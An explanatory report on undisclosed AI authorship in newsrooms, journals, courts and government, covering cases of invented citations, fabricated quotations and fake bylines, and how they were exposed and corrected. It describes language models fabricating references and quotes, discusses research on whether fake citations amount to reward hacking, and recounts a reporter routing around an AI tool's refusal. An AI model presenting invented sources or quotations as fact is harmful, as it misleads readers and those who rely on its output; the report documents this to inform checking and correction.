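# Undisclosed AI authorship in news, journals, law and government: how it is discovered, corrected and deterred

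## What undisclosed AI authorship is and which rules it breaks

In April 2026, South Africa withdrew its first draft national policy on artificial intelligence because the reference list cited nonexistent research. The minister responsible, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper verification, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026).

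Undisclosed AI authorship means publishing or filing text that AI wrote in substantial part, without telling readers, editors, clients or the court. The AI is nearly always a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that is trained on a huge body of text to write on request. Disclosure is a statement by an author or publisher that they used AI, and for what. News outlets, academic journals, law firms and government agencies have all published or filed undisclosed AI text since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Many of the rules this breaks were written before large language models existed.

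### From spell-checking to full generation

The phrase "in substantial part" is important because people give AI very different amounts of the work. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, covers the whole range.

| What the AI did | Who used it | What the outlet did |
|---|---|---|
| Proofread, checked spelling, suggested subheadings and some phrasings | Jo Tarnawsky, a former political chief of staff, for the Australian site Crikey | Took down the article and three earlier ones |
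| Refined the wording of a passage | A reporter at Marie Claire Australia | Found no breach of its AI policy, but removed the article |
| Condensed a longer draft | Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, for the Financial Times | Kept the article and added a note that it broke the rules |
| Drafted from 40,000 words of the author's own material | Cath Ellis, an academic, for the Sydney Morning Herald | Removed the article |
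| Wrote whole articles | Ventures Media, publisher of Elle in Belgium | Labelled the articles as AI-generated after a broadcaster asked about them |

The outlets' responses did not match how much AI the writers used. Crikey pulled four articles over AI use that was close to proofreading, if Tarnawsky's account is right. The Wall Street Journal defended a column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, who says he now writes everything using AI, saying nobody could doubt it was his genuine opinion. The outlets' rules explain most of the difference. Crikey prohibits contributors from using AI, whereas the Journal had published no AI guidelines for them.

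Most rules draw the line somewhere between correcting text and producing it. A typical policy, one journal's *Information Note to Authors on the Use of AI in Article Preparation*, requires authors to report any AI they used to create, review, revise or edit content, but not basic tools for grammar and spelling. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) asks authors to acknowledge a chatbot that drafted new text, and to give the prompts. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) found that, of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI outright, two allowed it without disclosure and the rest had no identifiable policy. Several newsrooms tolerate AI for research but ban it from writing. Rephrasing and condensing fall between correcting and producing text, and people disagree about them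 in good faith. Ellis, for example, maintains that her article was written with AI and not by it.

### Three separate wrongs

Coverage of AI scandals tends to run together non-disclosure, invented content and invented authors. Each can happen without the others, as cases from Tobitt's list show:

- Hausmann is a real professor, and the Financial Times objected only to AI's part in the writing of his column. That is non-disclosure alone.
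- The New York Times attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre words he never said, because a reporter took an AI tool's summary of his views for a quotation. The editors faulted the reporter's checking and did not say that AI had written the article.
- Sports Illustrated ran product reviews under made-up names, with AI-generated headshots. The supplier, AdVon Commerce, said humans wrote the reviews, which would make this a case of invented authors only. (Two sources told the site Futurism otherwise.)

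All three can also occur together. In 2025 Wired took down a story by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard after concluding that AI had fabricated all of it.

The harms also differ, because an invented quotation misleads readers about the facts, whereas undisclosed AI drafting of an accurate article misleads them only about how it was made. The 2025 retraction guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, list fictitious authorship and undisclosed AI involvement as separate grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

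### Why language models invent citations and quotations

A hallucination is false content that a language model produces as if it were fact, such as a court case or quotation that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to the two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, the model learns patterns from an enormous sample of text. It learns to spell correctly because the same spellings recur throughout the sample. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears once or never in the sample, the model can do little more than produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts of this kind. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. They also show, more generally, that a model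 generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge statements in a yes-or-no test of validity.

A citation combines several such facts in a fixed format. A model can easily reproduce the order of author, title, journal and year, but who wrote which paper is about as arbitrary as a birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles, all plausible but wrong.

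Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in more detail in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. Typically the model got the first author right and made up the rest.

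The second stage, post-training, turns the raw model into an assistant and could in principle teach it to admit when it doesn't know something. But the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and never scores lower than a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the average score only when *p* was above one half.

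OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the paper, compares two models on a factual quiz called SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A scoreboard that counts only correct answers ranks the older model higher.

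The user also has to ask the model for citations. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten commercial models without requesting references and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies. When asked for references, the models cited freely, but between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references, depending on the model, did not match a real work. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) made a more controlled comparison of twelve versions of openly downloadable models, using 900 questions from law, science and medicine. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions and somewhat reduced it in the versions without post-training. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points.

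Naboulsi rightly does not conclude that post-training rewards answers that look sourced, whether or not the sources exist, though the results could be read that way. Fabrication did not concentrate where that theory predicted, and a model simply following the request would produce the same numbers.

Newer models still fabricate references, though less often. Across the 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested, 55.4% of responses gave a fabricated reference, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined about half the requests and fabricated a reference in 21.3% of those it answered. The task was hard because each model had to supply one missing reference for a particular passage without web search, and most of the passages had already been published with a fabricated reference.

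*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that online search had no consistent effect on fabricated citations, although it should help by letting a model copy a record instead of composing one. A model's access to search is therefore a poor reason to skip checking its citations.

Quotations go wrong in a similar way. A model that summarises a speech produces likely wording and sometimes puts quotation marks around it. Nieman Lab reported that BBC journalists who reviewed AI assistants' answers in early 2025 found that 13% of the quotations drawn from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article cited. A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article, but the tool produced quotes without ever receiving the article.

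### Why invented content is easier to prove than AI authorship

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist, not a real work cited with errors. Anyone with access to the right index can check whether the work exists. Topaz and colleagues searched for each title in four bibliographic databases, treated a 90% match in wording as a possible match, and reviewed every possible match by hand. This method doesn't require judging style, though it can miss a real work that no database lists. Quotations are nearly as easy to check, because the speaker can usually be found. When the Toronto editor Nicholas Hune-Brown grew suspicious of a freelancer in 2025, he contacted people quoted in her earlier articles, and they denied speaking to her.

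AI authorship leaves nothing comparable to look up. He and Bu estimate how much AI text a large group of papers contains, but they say their method cannot judge a single paper or distinguish polishing from generation. Glynn (2024), in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, collected 500 papers that seemed to contain undeclared AI text. Most were recognizable from leftover chatbot text, meaning a chatbot's reply to its user that the authors had pasted in by mistake. Glynn points out that light proofreading would have removed this text without necessarily changing any invented content. In one *PLOS ONE* paper, the label of a ChatGPT button, "regenerate response", appeared in the reference list. The editors then checked the whole list and found that 18 of its 76 references appeared not to exist.

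Even when a writer admits using AI, it can remain unclear how much of the text the AI wrote. The detection software Pangram classified Druckenmiller's column as 100% AI. Druckenmiller admitted using AI but denied that it wrote the whole column, and nobody can tell from the published text which account is right.

Invented content is weaker evidence of AI authorship than it seems. A fabricated reference shows that nobody checked it, and it probably came from a language model. But a person may have written every sentence around it, and people also invented sources before 2022.

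### The basic duty in each institution

Newsrooms mostly write their own AI rules, which add to two older standards. What they print must be accurate, and the byline must name whoever wrote it. Ken Fisher, editor of the technology site Ars Technica, restated the accuracy standard when he apologised for AI-generated quotes in March 2026: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." Wired restated the byline standard after the Blanchard affair, saying that editors should have full confidence that writers are who they claim to be. Outlets differ on whether writers must also disclose AI use.

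Journals are closer to having a common rule. COPE (2023) holds that AI cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. Authors who use AI must state which tool they used and how, and they are responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts AI produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted the same principles in 2023. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance in January. Under the current text, ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors should describe their AI use in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper, and nondisclosure may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

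In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers the content of a filing and does not mention AI. A lawyer who presents a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have or are likely to have evidentiary support. Invented citations therefore breach the rule, but a lawyer who files an AI-drafted brief with sound citations does not breach it by failing to disclose the AI, although some judges separately order disclosure. A scientist who fails to disclose that AI drafted a paper breaks COPE's rule whether or not the citations are sound.

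When a consultant writes a report for a government agency, the consultant's duties come mainly from the contract. The contract will normally require competent work, and a report that relies on nonexistent sources is hard to call competent. Whether the consultant must also disclose AI use may depend on whether the agency put that requirement in the contract. The agency is also responsible to the public for whatever it publishes, whoever drafted it.

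### Forms of correction

An editor's note is a public notice attached to an article that describes what was wrong and what the outlet changed or removed. The note on Hausmann's column identifies both the AI use and the rule against it. Other notices give much less detail. The Guardian took down an article by the freelancer whom Hune-Brown had investigated, citing only "editorial standards reasons" without saying what was wrong.

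In a retraction, a publisher formally withdraws a work but keeps the record of its publication. COPE recommends publishing a retraction notice as soon as an editor is convinced that a paper is seriously unreliable. If a credible concern will take months to resolve, COPE recommends an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers in the meantime. Governments can do something similar. ITWeb reported that Malatsi formally withdrew the South African draft through a notice in the Government Gazette dated 12 June.

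A silent correction changes or removes a published text without a notice saying so. In May 2026 The Telegraph deleted a paragraph that looked like a chatbot's editing suggestion, and declined to comment. Glynn calls the same practice in journals "stealth" corrections and counts five among the 500 papers. Once the visible error is gone, readers have no warning that the rest of the text may need checking.

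A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes, such as a fine, a struck filing or a referral to the bar, the body that licenses lawyers. It punishes the lawyer and, when the judge explains it in a public order, also puts the error on record. A refund is the contractual remedy, in which the consultant returns some or all of the fee. It compensates the client, but the faulty report stays in circulation unless someone also withdraws or replaces it.

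## News outlets: how AI-written articles get in, come to light and are corrected

News outlets mostly police themselves, checking their own articles and deciding what to tell readers when the checks fail. AI-written articles have got past those checks in four ways: publishers have generated them, bought them from a supplier, commissioned them from a person who doesn't exist, or received them from a real writer who used AI against the rules.

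### Publishers that generate the articles themselves

The earliest case in Tobitt's tracker involves the technology site CNET. In November 2022 its personal-finance team, CNET Money, began testing an in-house AI engine on short explainers about financial services. Editors generated an outline for each story, then expanded and edited the AI's draft before publishing it. By the time the practice became public in January 2023, the team had published 77 of these stories, about 1% of the site's output in that period. After critics found factual errors in one story, CNET Money audited all 77 and issued corrections on 41.

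CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said a small number of the stories needed substantial correction. Others had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. CNET paused the tool, changed the byline on the stories to CNET Money and displayed the AI disclosure more clearly.

So more than half the stories needed correcting after an editor had worked on them. Without a matching audit of human-written explainers, the figure can't show how much worse the AI drafts were, but it does show that the editors missed a lot. Guglielmo described editing the drafts but didn't mention fact-checking, which is a separate job. The damage to CNET's reputation outlasted the test. Techdirt reported that Wikipedia's editors stopped rating the site as "generally reliable".

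The Daily Beast later tried using AI, with guardrails, for 150-word news summaries, and an error got through there too, according to *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026).

AI stories made up a hundredth of CNET's site, but Brown Brothers Media, a company run by three Australian brothers, built its whole business on them. It buys online publications that already have a reputation, such as VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily, and fills them with AI-generated articles. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated the company for the technology site Futurism in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* and counted many thousands of these articles a month. Former insiders told them that the company had fired a large share of its writers in 2024 as it took up generative AI. In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month across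 its sites. According to AV Club's *Read This*, the investigation put the company's traffic above that of the American broadcaster NPR.

Many of the bylines named people who did not exist. Tangermann (2026) reported in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer* that Space Daily, for instance, published under the name of a NASA engineer whom the company had invented. One Space Daily article from April 2026 opened with leftover chatbot text about having all the verified sources needed to start writing.

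When Futurism began asking questions, the company deleted large amounts of content. Justin Brown, a co-founder, then admitted that until May 2026 its sites had used bylines that did not identify real people, some of them with false credentials. He said the company had stopped this and that human editors now reviewed and approved AI-assisted drafts. Futurism still found what looked like fully AI-generated articles under names such as "VegOut Editorial Team". Some were personal essays, which are supposed to describe a real person's experiences.

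Brown Brothers Media advertises 13 independently edited sites and more than 25 editors and writers on the *Our Publications* page of its website. Even at 3,000 articles a month, 25 staff would each have to handle 120, or about six every working day.

Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing, at least temporarily, within two weeks of the investigation. Most of its traffic seemed to come from Google. Google had given Futurism only a generic comment before the story was published, but appeared to act against the sites afterward, according to Harrison Dupré and Christian's follow-up, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026). The company may therefore have stopped because it was losing readers, regardless of what it thought of its own standards.

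Cleveland.com, the website of the Ohio newspaper The Plain Dealer, put government reporter Kaitlin Durbin's name on an AI-assisted story that she had nothing to do with. The story, about a county official stepping down, came from the site's Express Desk, which uses AI tools and has staff review the results. Durbin was on her honeymoon when it appeared. On 7 September 2026 she complained publicly that she "did not write or review a word of it" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*). The site replaced her name with the desk's and added a note that a reporter's byline had appeared in error. The note does not mention AI, so readers have to find the desk's biography to learn that AI was involved.

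Articles under a real person's byline may also be written partly or wholly by AI. On 8 October 2026 the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles by one writer, Cris Tolomia, equivalent to one every nine minutes over an eight-hour day. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimated the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day, mostly rewrites of other outlets' stories done with heavy help from AI. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist fired by Clickout Media saw robot reporter take over their byline*, also reported that an AI reporter took over the byline of a journalist fired by Clickout Media, a search-marketing company that bought several gaming sites.

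Other sites seem to have no newsroom at all, and several came to light when the software made a mistake that a local reporter wouldn't make, or contacted a real person:

- London News North ran a story about a school becoming apartments for seniors in Enfield, which is a district of north London. The story appeared to come from a Connecticut newspaper and concerned Enfield, Connecticut, as Tameez (2026), in *A group of AI-generated local news websites*, noted.
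- The Wire by Acutus sent a man a request for a written interview with loaded questions. He passed it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, who found that the email and the reporter who had signed it were both machine-generated. A detector scan then classified 69% of the site's articles as entirely AI-written, according to Tom's Hardware.
- The South Florida Standard, a supposed local newspaper, shut down after the Florida Trib and the podcast Question Everything found that its whole staff was fake, as Harrison Dupré, in *An Entire “Local Newspaper” Just Shut Down*, reported.

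### Articles from an outside supplier

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer both published a summer reading list that included books that don't exist. King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made content to newspapers, supplied the list in a supplement called the Heat Index. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used an AI agent to create the list and hadn't told King Features. The Sun-Times inserted the supplement without having its editors review it or telling readers that an outside company had made it.

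Each party had relied on the one before it. King Features had a strict policy against AI-created content, but a policy can't reveal AI use that a freelancer doesn't disclose. Nobody further along looked up the titles, although one search per book would have been enough to catch the problem.

The Sun-Times removed the section from its electronic edition and explained to readers how it had got into the paper. It now requires licensed content to meet its editorial standards and carry a label identifying it as third-party material. The Inquirer's editor called the use of AI a serious breach of policy and said the paper was looking at better vetting of supplements. King Features dropped the freelancer.

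The reading list was provably wrong because it included books that did not exist. At Sports Illustrated, whose publisher, the Arena Group, bought product reviews from AdVon Commerce, the parties still disagreed about whether AI had written anything. Futurism exposed the reviewers as made up in November 2023, after finding one of their portraits for sale on a site that sells AI-generated headshots. CBS News reported that information about the reviewers disappeared from the magazine's site after Futurism contacted the Arena Group.

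Arena then said AdVon had denied that AI wrote the reviews and had said it used software to catch both plagiarism and AI text. According to AdVon, the false names were pen names that protected the writers' privacy. Arena said it did not condone the pen names. It removed the reviews and ended the partnership.

Futurism replied that Arena's investigation was little more than asking AdVon and believing the answer, according to The Deep Dive's *Sports Illustrated Published Content from Fake Authors*. Arena's statement does rest entirely on AdVon's assurances. Futurism later obtained an internal training video, which it described in an investigation partly reproduced on downes.ca. In the video, an AdVon manager opens a list of the best yoga mats credited to one of the fake Sports Illustrated reviewers, and the article's source field reads "AI".

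The video is strong evidence that AdVon used AI for at least some articles under these names, but it doesn't show how AdVon produced every review that Sports Illustrated ran. Indicator estimated that AdVon produced between 10,000 and 90,000 AI-assisted reviews for more than 150 publishers. It also cited Futurism's finding that the bylines on several AdVon articles had changed to names matching those of the chief executive's wife and mother.

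The Deep Dive found that at least one of the Sports Illustrated reviews had a disclaimer in small print below the title. It stated that a third party had created the content without the magazine's editorial staff, but did not disclose that the reviewers were invented or mention any use of AI.

### Articles by people who do not exist

An invented author can also approach an outlet directly, as a freelancer. Wired published a story by "Margaux Blanchard" in May 2025 and took it down soon afterwards because of an unusual request for payment. Its editors had not looked closely enough until then to see that the story was an AI fabrication. Wired said the story did not get a proper fact-check or a final edit by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

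Other outlets still had Blanchard's work online. Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, received a suspicious pitch from her and alerted Press Gazette, which tried and failed to verify the people named in most of her published articles. Business Insider, SFGate and Cone Magazine removed her work after Press Gazette began looking into it. The story broke in August 2025, about three months after Wired took down her article.

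Business Insider published two first-person essays by a contributor who had misrepresented their identity. It removed them, investigated further, and by September had taken down 38 essays in total. The Washington Post reported that editor's notes had replaced the author pages of 19 people. Jamie Heller, Business Insider's editor-in-chief, told staff that the additional removals reflected concerns about the authors' identity or truthfulness. The total could therefore include essays by people who used a false name or made up an anecdote, so it is not a count of AI-written essays.

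Heller said the investigation had found no such problem in news articles or videos. First-person essays probably suit an invented author better because the writer may be the only source, whereas an editor can phone the people quoted in a news article.

The Mississippi Free Press also discovered its invented columnist through a request for payment. It published a column about the gig economy on 7 April 2026, and the opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, saw nothing odd in it until the author sent an invoice in a different name. He then found that the social media links in the author's email signature were all dead or had never existed. Another editor told him he had had the same experience with this writer but had spotted the deception before publishing. The author's portrait was also AI-generated. After noticing similar signs, Edwards pulled three scheduled columns by other new authors.

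Payment works as a check because AI can supply an article, a face and a biography, but a real person has to collect the fee. The check comes late, since in both cases the outlet had already published the piece. It also fails if the person behind the invented author can bill under the invented name.

Some editors have caught dishonest freelancers earlier. Nicholas Hune-Brown of The Local, a Toronto magazine, had accepted a pitch about "membership medicine" from a writer called Victoria Goldiee when he began to doubt that she was in Toronto. The outlets she claimed to have written for were widely scattered, and she said she had already done several interviews for an article he had only just commissioned. Nuñez (2026), in *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, describes how the pitch led him to stories she had placed elsewhere. Hune-Brown later spoke to Goldiee on the phone,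 so there was a real person behind the name. Her case mainly involves invented content.

The Grind, another Toronto magazine, had to delay its food issue in June 2025. One piece about two local restaurants included quotations and descriptions of the interiors, but the editors learned that its author lived outside Canada. The author admitted that the people and places were "fictional composites". The editors then checked the other articles they had commissioned and strongly suspected AI use in seven. When they asked for sources, some writers supplied fake phone numbers and broken links.

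Many people who invent freelancers presumably want the fee, but an invented author can also be used to promote an advertiser's products. Futurism (2026) reported that Press Gazette had found that four finance writers who promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes and HuffPost were probably fake and were all connected to a publicity firm for blockchain companies.

### Articles by staff reporters and regular contributors

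Real journalists have mostly got into trouble by letting AI handle other people's words. On Friday 13 February 2026 Ars Technica published an article with quotations that the software engineer Scott Shambaugh had never said or written. The reporter was Benj Edwards, who covered AI for the site. By his own account, he was working while unwell, and the error arose in several steps:

1. He wanted to add material from a new blog post by Shambaugh to an existing draft. He tried an experimental tool, built on Claude Code, to extract relevant passages word for word.
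2. The tool refused, because the post described harassment and this set off its content restrictions.
3. Edwards pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. Somewhere in that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which went into his outline notes.
5. He used the paraphrase in the article as quotation without checking it against the post.

If this account is right, Edwards had asked for exact quotations, so he didn't suspect a passage in his notes that read like one. Checking it against the original, a public blog post, would have taken minutes.

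Ars Technica retracted the article by Sunday. Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief, apologised to Shambaugh and to readers, and said in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) that a review of recent work had found no other problems. The site later fired Edwards.

It also changed its rules, which had banned publishing AI-generated material unless the site labelled it and used it for demonstration. A reporter who used AI only to collect quotations might not have thought the ban applied to him. The new guidelines bar AI tools from generating, extracting or summarising anything the site attributes to a named source, including paraphrases.

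The false quotation attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, got into The New York Times in April through much the same mistake. In the invented sentence, he called members of Parliament who switch parties "turncoats" and said they should resign that night and run again. In the speech that the corrected article quotes, he said that constituents should be able to petition to remove such members. The AI had changed his proposal as well as his words. The Times took more than two weeks to correct it.

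The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). Soon after the correction, the Times emailed its freelancers to remind them not to submit anything that generative AI had produced or modified. A spokesperson said the email had nothing to do with recent events.

Earlier in the year, the Times had published a book review by a freelancer, Alex Preston, that contained material from a Guardian review of the same novel. An AI tool he used on the draft had added the material. Preston didn't notice, but a reader did. The problem was plagiarism, not fabrication, so a search for nonexistent sources would not have caught it. The Times ended its relationship with Preston.

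Ordinary editing is a weak defence against false quotations, because editors mostly work on the prose and trust the writer's quotations. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes before he discovered 26 faulty quotations in it.

### What exposes the articles

Tobitt's tracker had 30 entries on 18 September 2026. The table sorts them by what first exposed each case, as far as the entry makes that clear.

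| What first exposed the case | Entries | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter at another outlet | 8 | Brown Brothers Media; Sports Illustrated; Elle in Belgium; Business Insider's 38 essays; the gaming sites that Clickout Media bought; Peter Vandermeersch's blog; two sets of fake experts |
| Leftover chatbot text | 3 | Marie Claire Australia; Bristol Live; The Telegraph |
| A reader | 3 | New York Times book review; Crikey; Wall Street Journal |
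| An invoice or payment request | 2 | Mississippi Free Press; Margaux Blanchard at Wired |
| A person whom the article named, or whose byline it carried | 2 | Harper's Bazaar in the Netherlands; Cleveland.com |
| An editor's doubts about a freelancer | 2 | Victoria Goldiee; The Grind |
| An AI-text detector | 0 | |
| Not stated | 10 | CNET; the summer reading list; Ars Technica; the Poilievre quotation; Financial Times; Sydney Morning Herald; Berlingske; Politiken; two altered images |

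Some of these placements are judgment calls. Readers spotted the leftover text at Bristol Live, for example, while it took an odd payment request, a wary editor and a reporter to fully expose the Blanchard affair. The entries also vary in kind, since two concern images, two concern fake experts whom real journalists quoted, and two cover different stages of the Blanchard affair.

More importantly, the tracker includes only cases that came to light. It can't show which method of discovery works best, because nobody knows how many articles each method missed. It probably also overstates reporters' role, since four of the eight cases in the top row appear to come from Press Gazette's own reporting.

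Even so, The Grind is the only publication on the list whose own checks stopped AI-written articles before publication. The other 29 entries all involve something that was published. There are surely other outlets that stopped such articles, but successful checks rarely make news.

Nearly every trace in the table also depends on a mistake that a more careful person could avoid. They can remove leftover text in one read-through, and someone writing under an invented name can put the same name on the invoice. If a real writer publishes an accurate AI-written article with no leftover text, the main remaining clue is its style. In the Crikey and Wall Street Journal cases, readers suspected AI from the published text, and the writers then admitted to using it.

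Detection software may come to play a larger part in exposing AI-written articles. The tracker gives detector scores for the Financial Times and Wall Street Journal columns, though it's unclear whether a score started either inquiry. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that in November 2026 readers posted detector results for a New York Times opinion essay whose author denies using AI.

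### What corrections leave out

The Times's note on the book review is among the fullest in the tracker. It explains that an AI tool added material from a named Guardian review, that the reviewer failed to remove it, and that he said he hadn't used AI in his earlier reviews. The Times adds that it found no issues in those pieces but doesn't say how it checked. The note on the Poilievre quotation is similarly frank about the error but doesn't say how the paper learned of it.

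Most removals come with much less. Four publications took down articles by Victoria Goldiee, and their notices make an unusually direct comparison because the writer was the same:

| Publication | What it told readers |
|---|---|
| The Guardian | It removed the article for "editorial standards reasons" |
| Outrider | The article did not meet its standards, and it regretted the error |
| Dwell | An investigation found that the article did not meet its standards; it apologised to readers and to the sources cited |
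| Journal of the Law Society of Scotland | The quotations were probably fabricated and falsely attributed to the interviewees |

Only the Scottish journal's readers could learn that the quotations were probably false. Its editor, Joshua King, also apologised to the people quoted. Anyone who had relied on one of the other articles would know that something was wrong, but not whether to distrust the facts, the quotations or the writer's identity.

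Outlets may write vaguely about suspected AI use because they can't prove it. The Martello Journal, a small literary publication, faced this problem on 30 November 2026, when anonymous tipsters accused a contributor of relying on AI. *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) describes at length the tip, the journal's review and its conclusion that the contributor had submitted AI-generated work. The journal withheld the contributor's name because the contributor denied the allegation and the editors did not consider themselves experts. Readers can therefore see how the journal reached its decision, but can't check the same writer's work elsewhere.

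The Washington Sun, which bans AI from writing and editing stories, announced a broader clean-up on 7 December. It said it had found "a number of recent stories" that broke this rule. The outlet took down some and edited others to remove "any suspected AI-generated content", according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI*. It replaced at least one article entirely with an editor's note. The announcement does not give the total number of stories affected. The word "suspected" suggests that the editors were unsure which passages AI had written. If so, they may have cut human sentences and kept some of the AI's.

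When an outlet corrects an article without saying so, people who read the earlier version have no way to learn that it changed. In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool from its owner, McClatchy, to produce a version of its reporters' work on sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress for a different audience. One sentence in the AI version mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The reporters behind the original had reviewed the AI version, as company policy required, and missed the error. The paper removed the line without a correction, which CJR considered an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. A McClatchy executive described the change as part of normal editing, because it had been unclear which anonymous witness had made a statement.

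The Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar at first corrected an article without disclosing that it had used AI. In January 2025 the novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss noticed that the magazine's list of the best Dutch books of 2024 described his plot wrongly. He asked ChatGPT what his book was about and got a similar description. The magazine took the article down, fixed the errors and republished it, but didn't answer his questions about AI. It admitted using AI only after the broadcaster NOS asked, when the corrections had already removed the best evidence of how the article was produced.

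Dismissals are more visible. Ars Technica fired its reporter, King Features and the Times cut off their freelancers, and Berlingske suspended the journalist whose AI tool had made up expert quotes. Readers can tell from this that the outlet took the matter seriously and whom it blamed, but they learn why the editors missed the error only if the outlet explains it. Wired did, when it admitted to skipping its usual checks, and so did Edwards at the Mississippi Free Press, who wrote that "the mistake was mine". In its note on the removed column, however, his paper said only that the column did not meet its standards.

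Readers find it hardest to judge whether older articles have the same fault. When someone has checked, the first discovery has usually been a small part of the problem. Errors in one CNET story led to an audit and 41 corrections, and Business Insider removed 36 more essays after discovering two false ones. Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, noticed AI-generated quotations in two of his own articles in late 2025 and left them uncorrected. A journalist at NRC, the Dutch newspaper Vandermeersch once edited, then checked his blog and couldn't verify quotations in 15 of its 53 posts.

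## Academic journals: leftover chatbot text, invented references and retraction

Journals spend far longer on a text than newspapers do. A paper usually takes months to be published after submission, and specialists in its field read it first. Papers that cite nonexistent research are still published, largely because nobody who handles a paper after submission has the specific job of checking that every reference exists.

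### Who handles a paper and what they check

Under COPE's rules, authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including the references. *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) advises them to look up any reference from a chatbot on the publisher's website or in a database such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Many evidently don't, and some may not know that a reference came from a chatbot. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) points out that Google Scholar and reference-management software can already contain fake entries, which authors then copy in good faith.

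An editor decides whether a paper is worth reviewing and sends it to a few other researchers, who judge its methods and conclusions. These reviewers might recognise a fake reference in their own specialty, but are unlikely to notice one outside it unless they look it up. Thomson (2026), in *who should be checking for AI generated references?*, allows three minutes per reference, which adds an hour to the review of a paper with 20. The median paper that Sakai and colleagues examined had 39, so checking them all would take almost two hours. Thomson expects that this duty would put off reviewers, who are already hard to find, and argues that publishers should at least check for fake references before sending a paper out.

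After acceptance, a copy editor and a typesetter go through the references one by one, mainly to format them. Copy editors sometimes catch a fake reference because it has no DOI (the permanent identifier publishers assign to articles) or its link is dead, as the podcast Veterinary Vertex describes. But many real books and older articles have no DOI either, so a missing DOI is only a reason to ask the author.

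### Leftover chatbot text

Leftover chatbot text is the easiest trace to find. Alex Glynn's collection, Academ-AI, gathers papers with wording typical of a chatbot talking to its user. About one in seven of the first 500 examples addressed the reader as "you", often to ask for more details. Another 58 contained the button label "regenerate response", and 8.6% of the 500 included a statement that a language model had written the text. One of these was a report on the treatment of a four-month-old girl, interrupted by an apology for having no access to patient data.

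Glynn has since expanded the collection to 768 examples from journals, conference proceedings and textbooks. In the analysis of the first 500, about one in five came from a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text. The journals involved tended to charge authors more and have higher citation scores than their peers. Weak editing may be one reason, but prominent journals also have more readers, so someone is more likely to notice a stray sentence.

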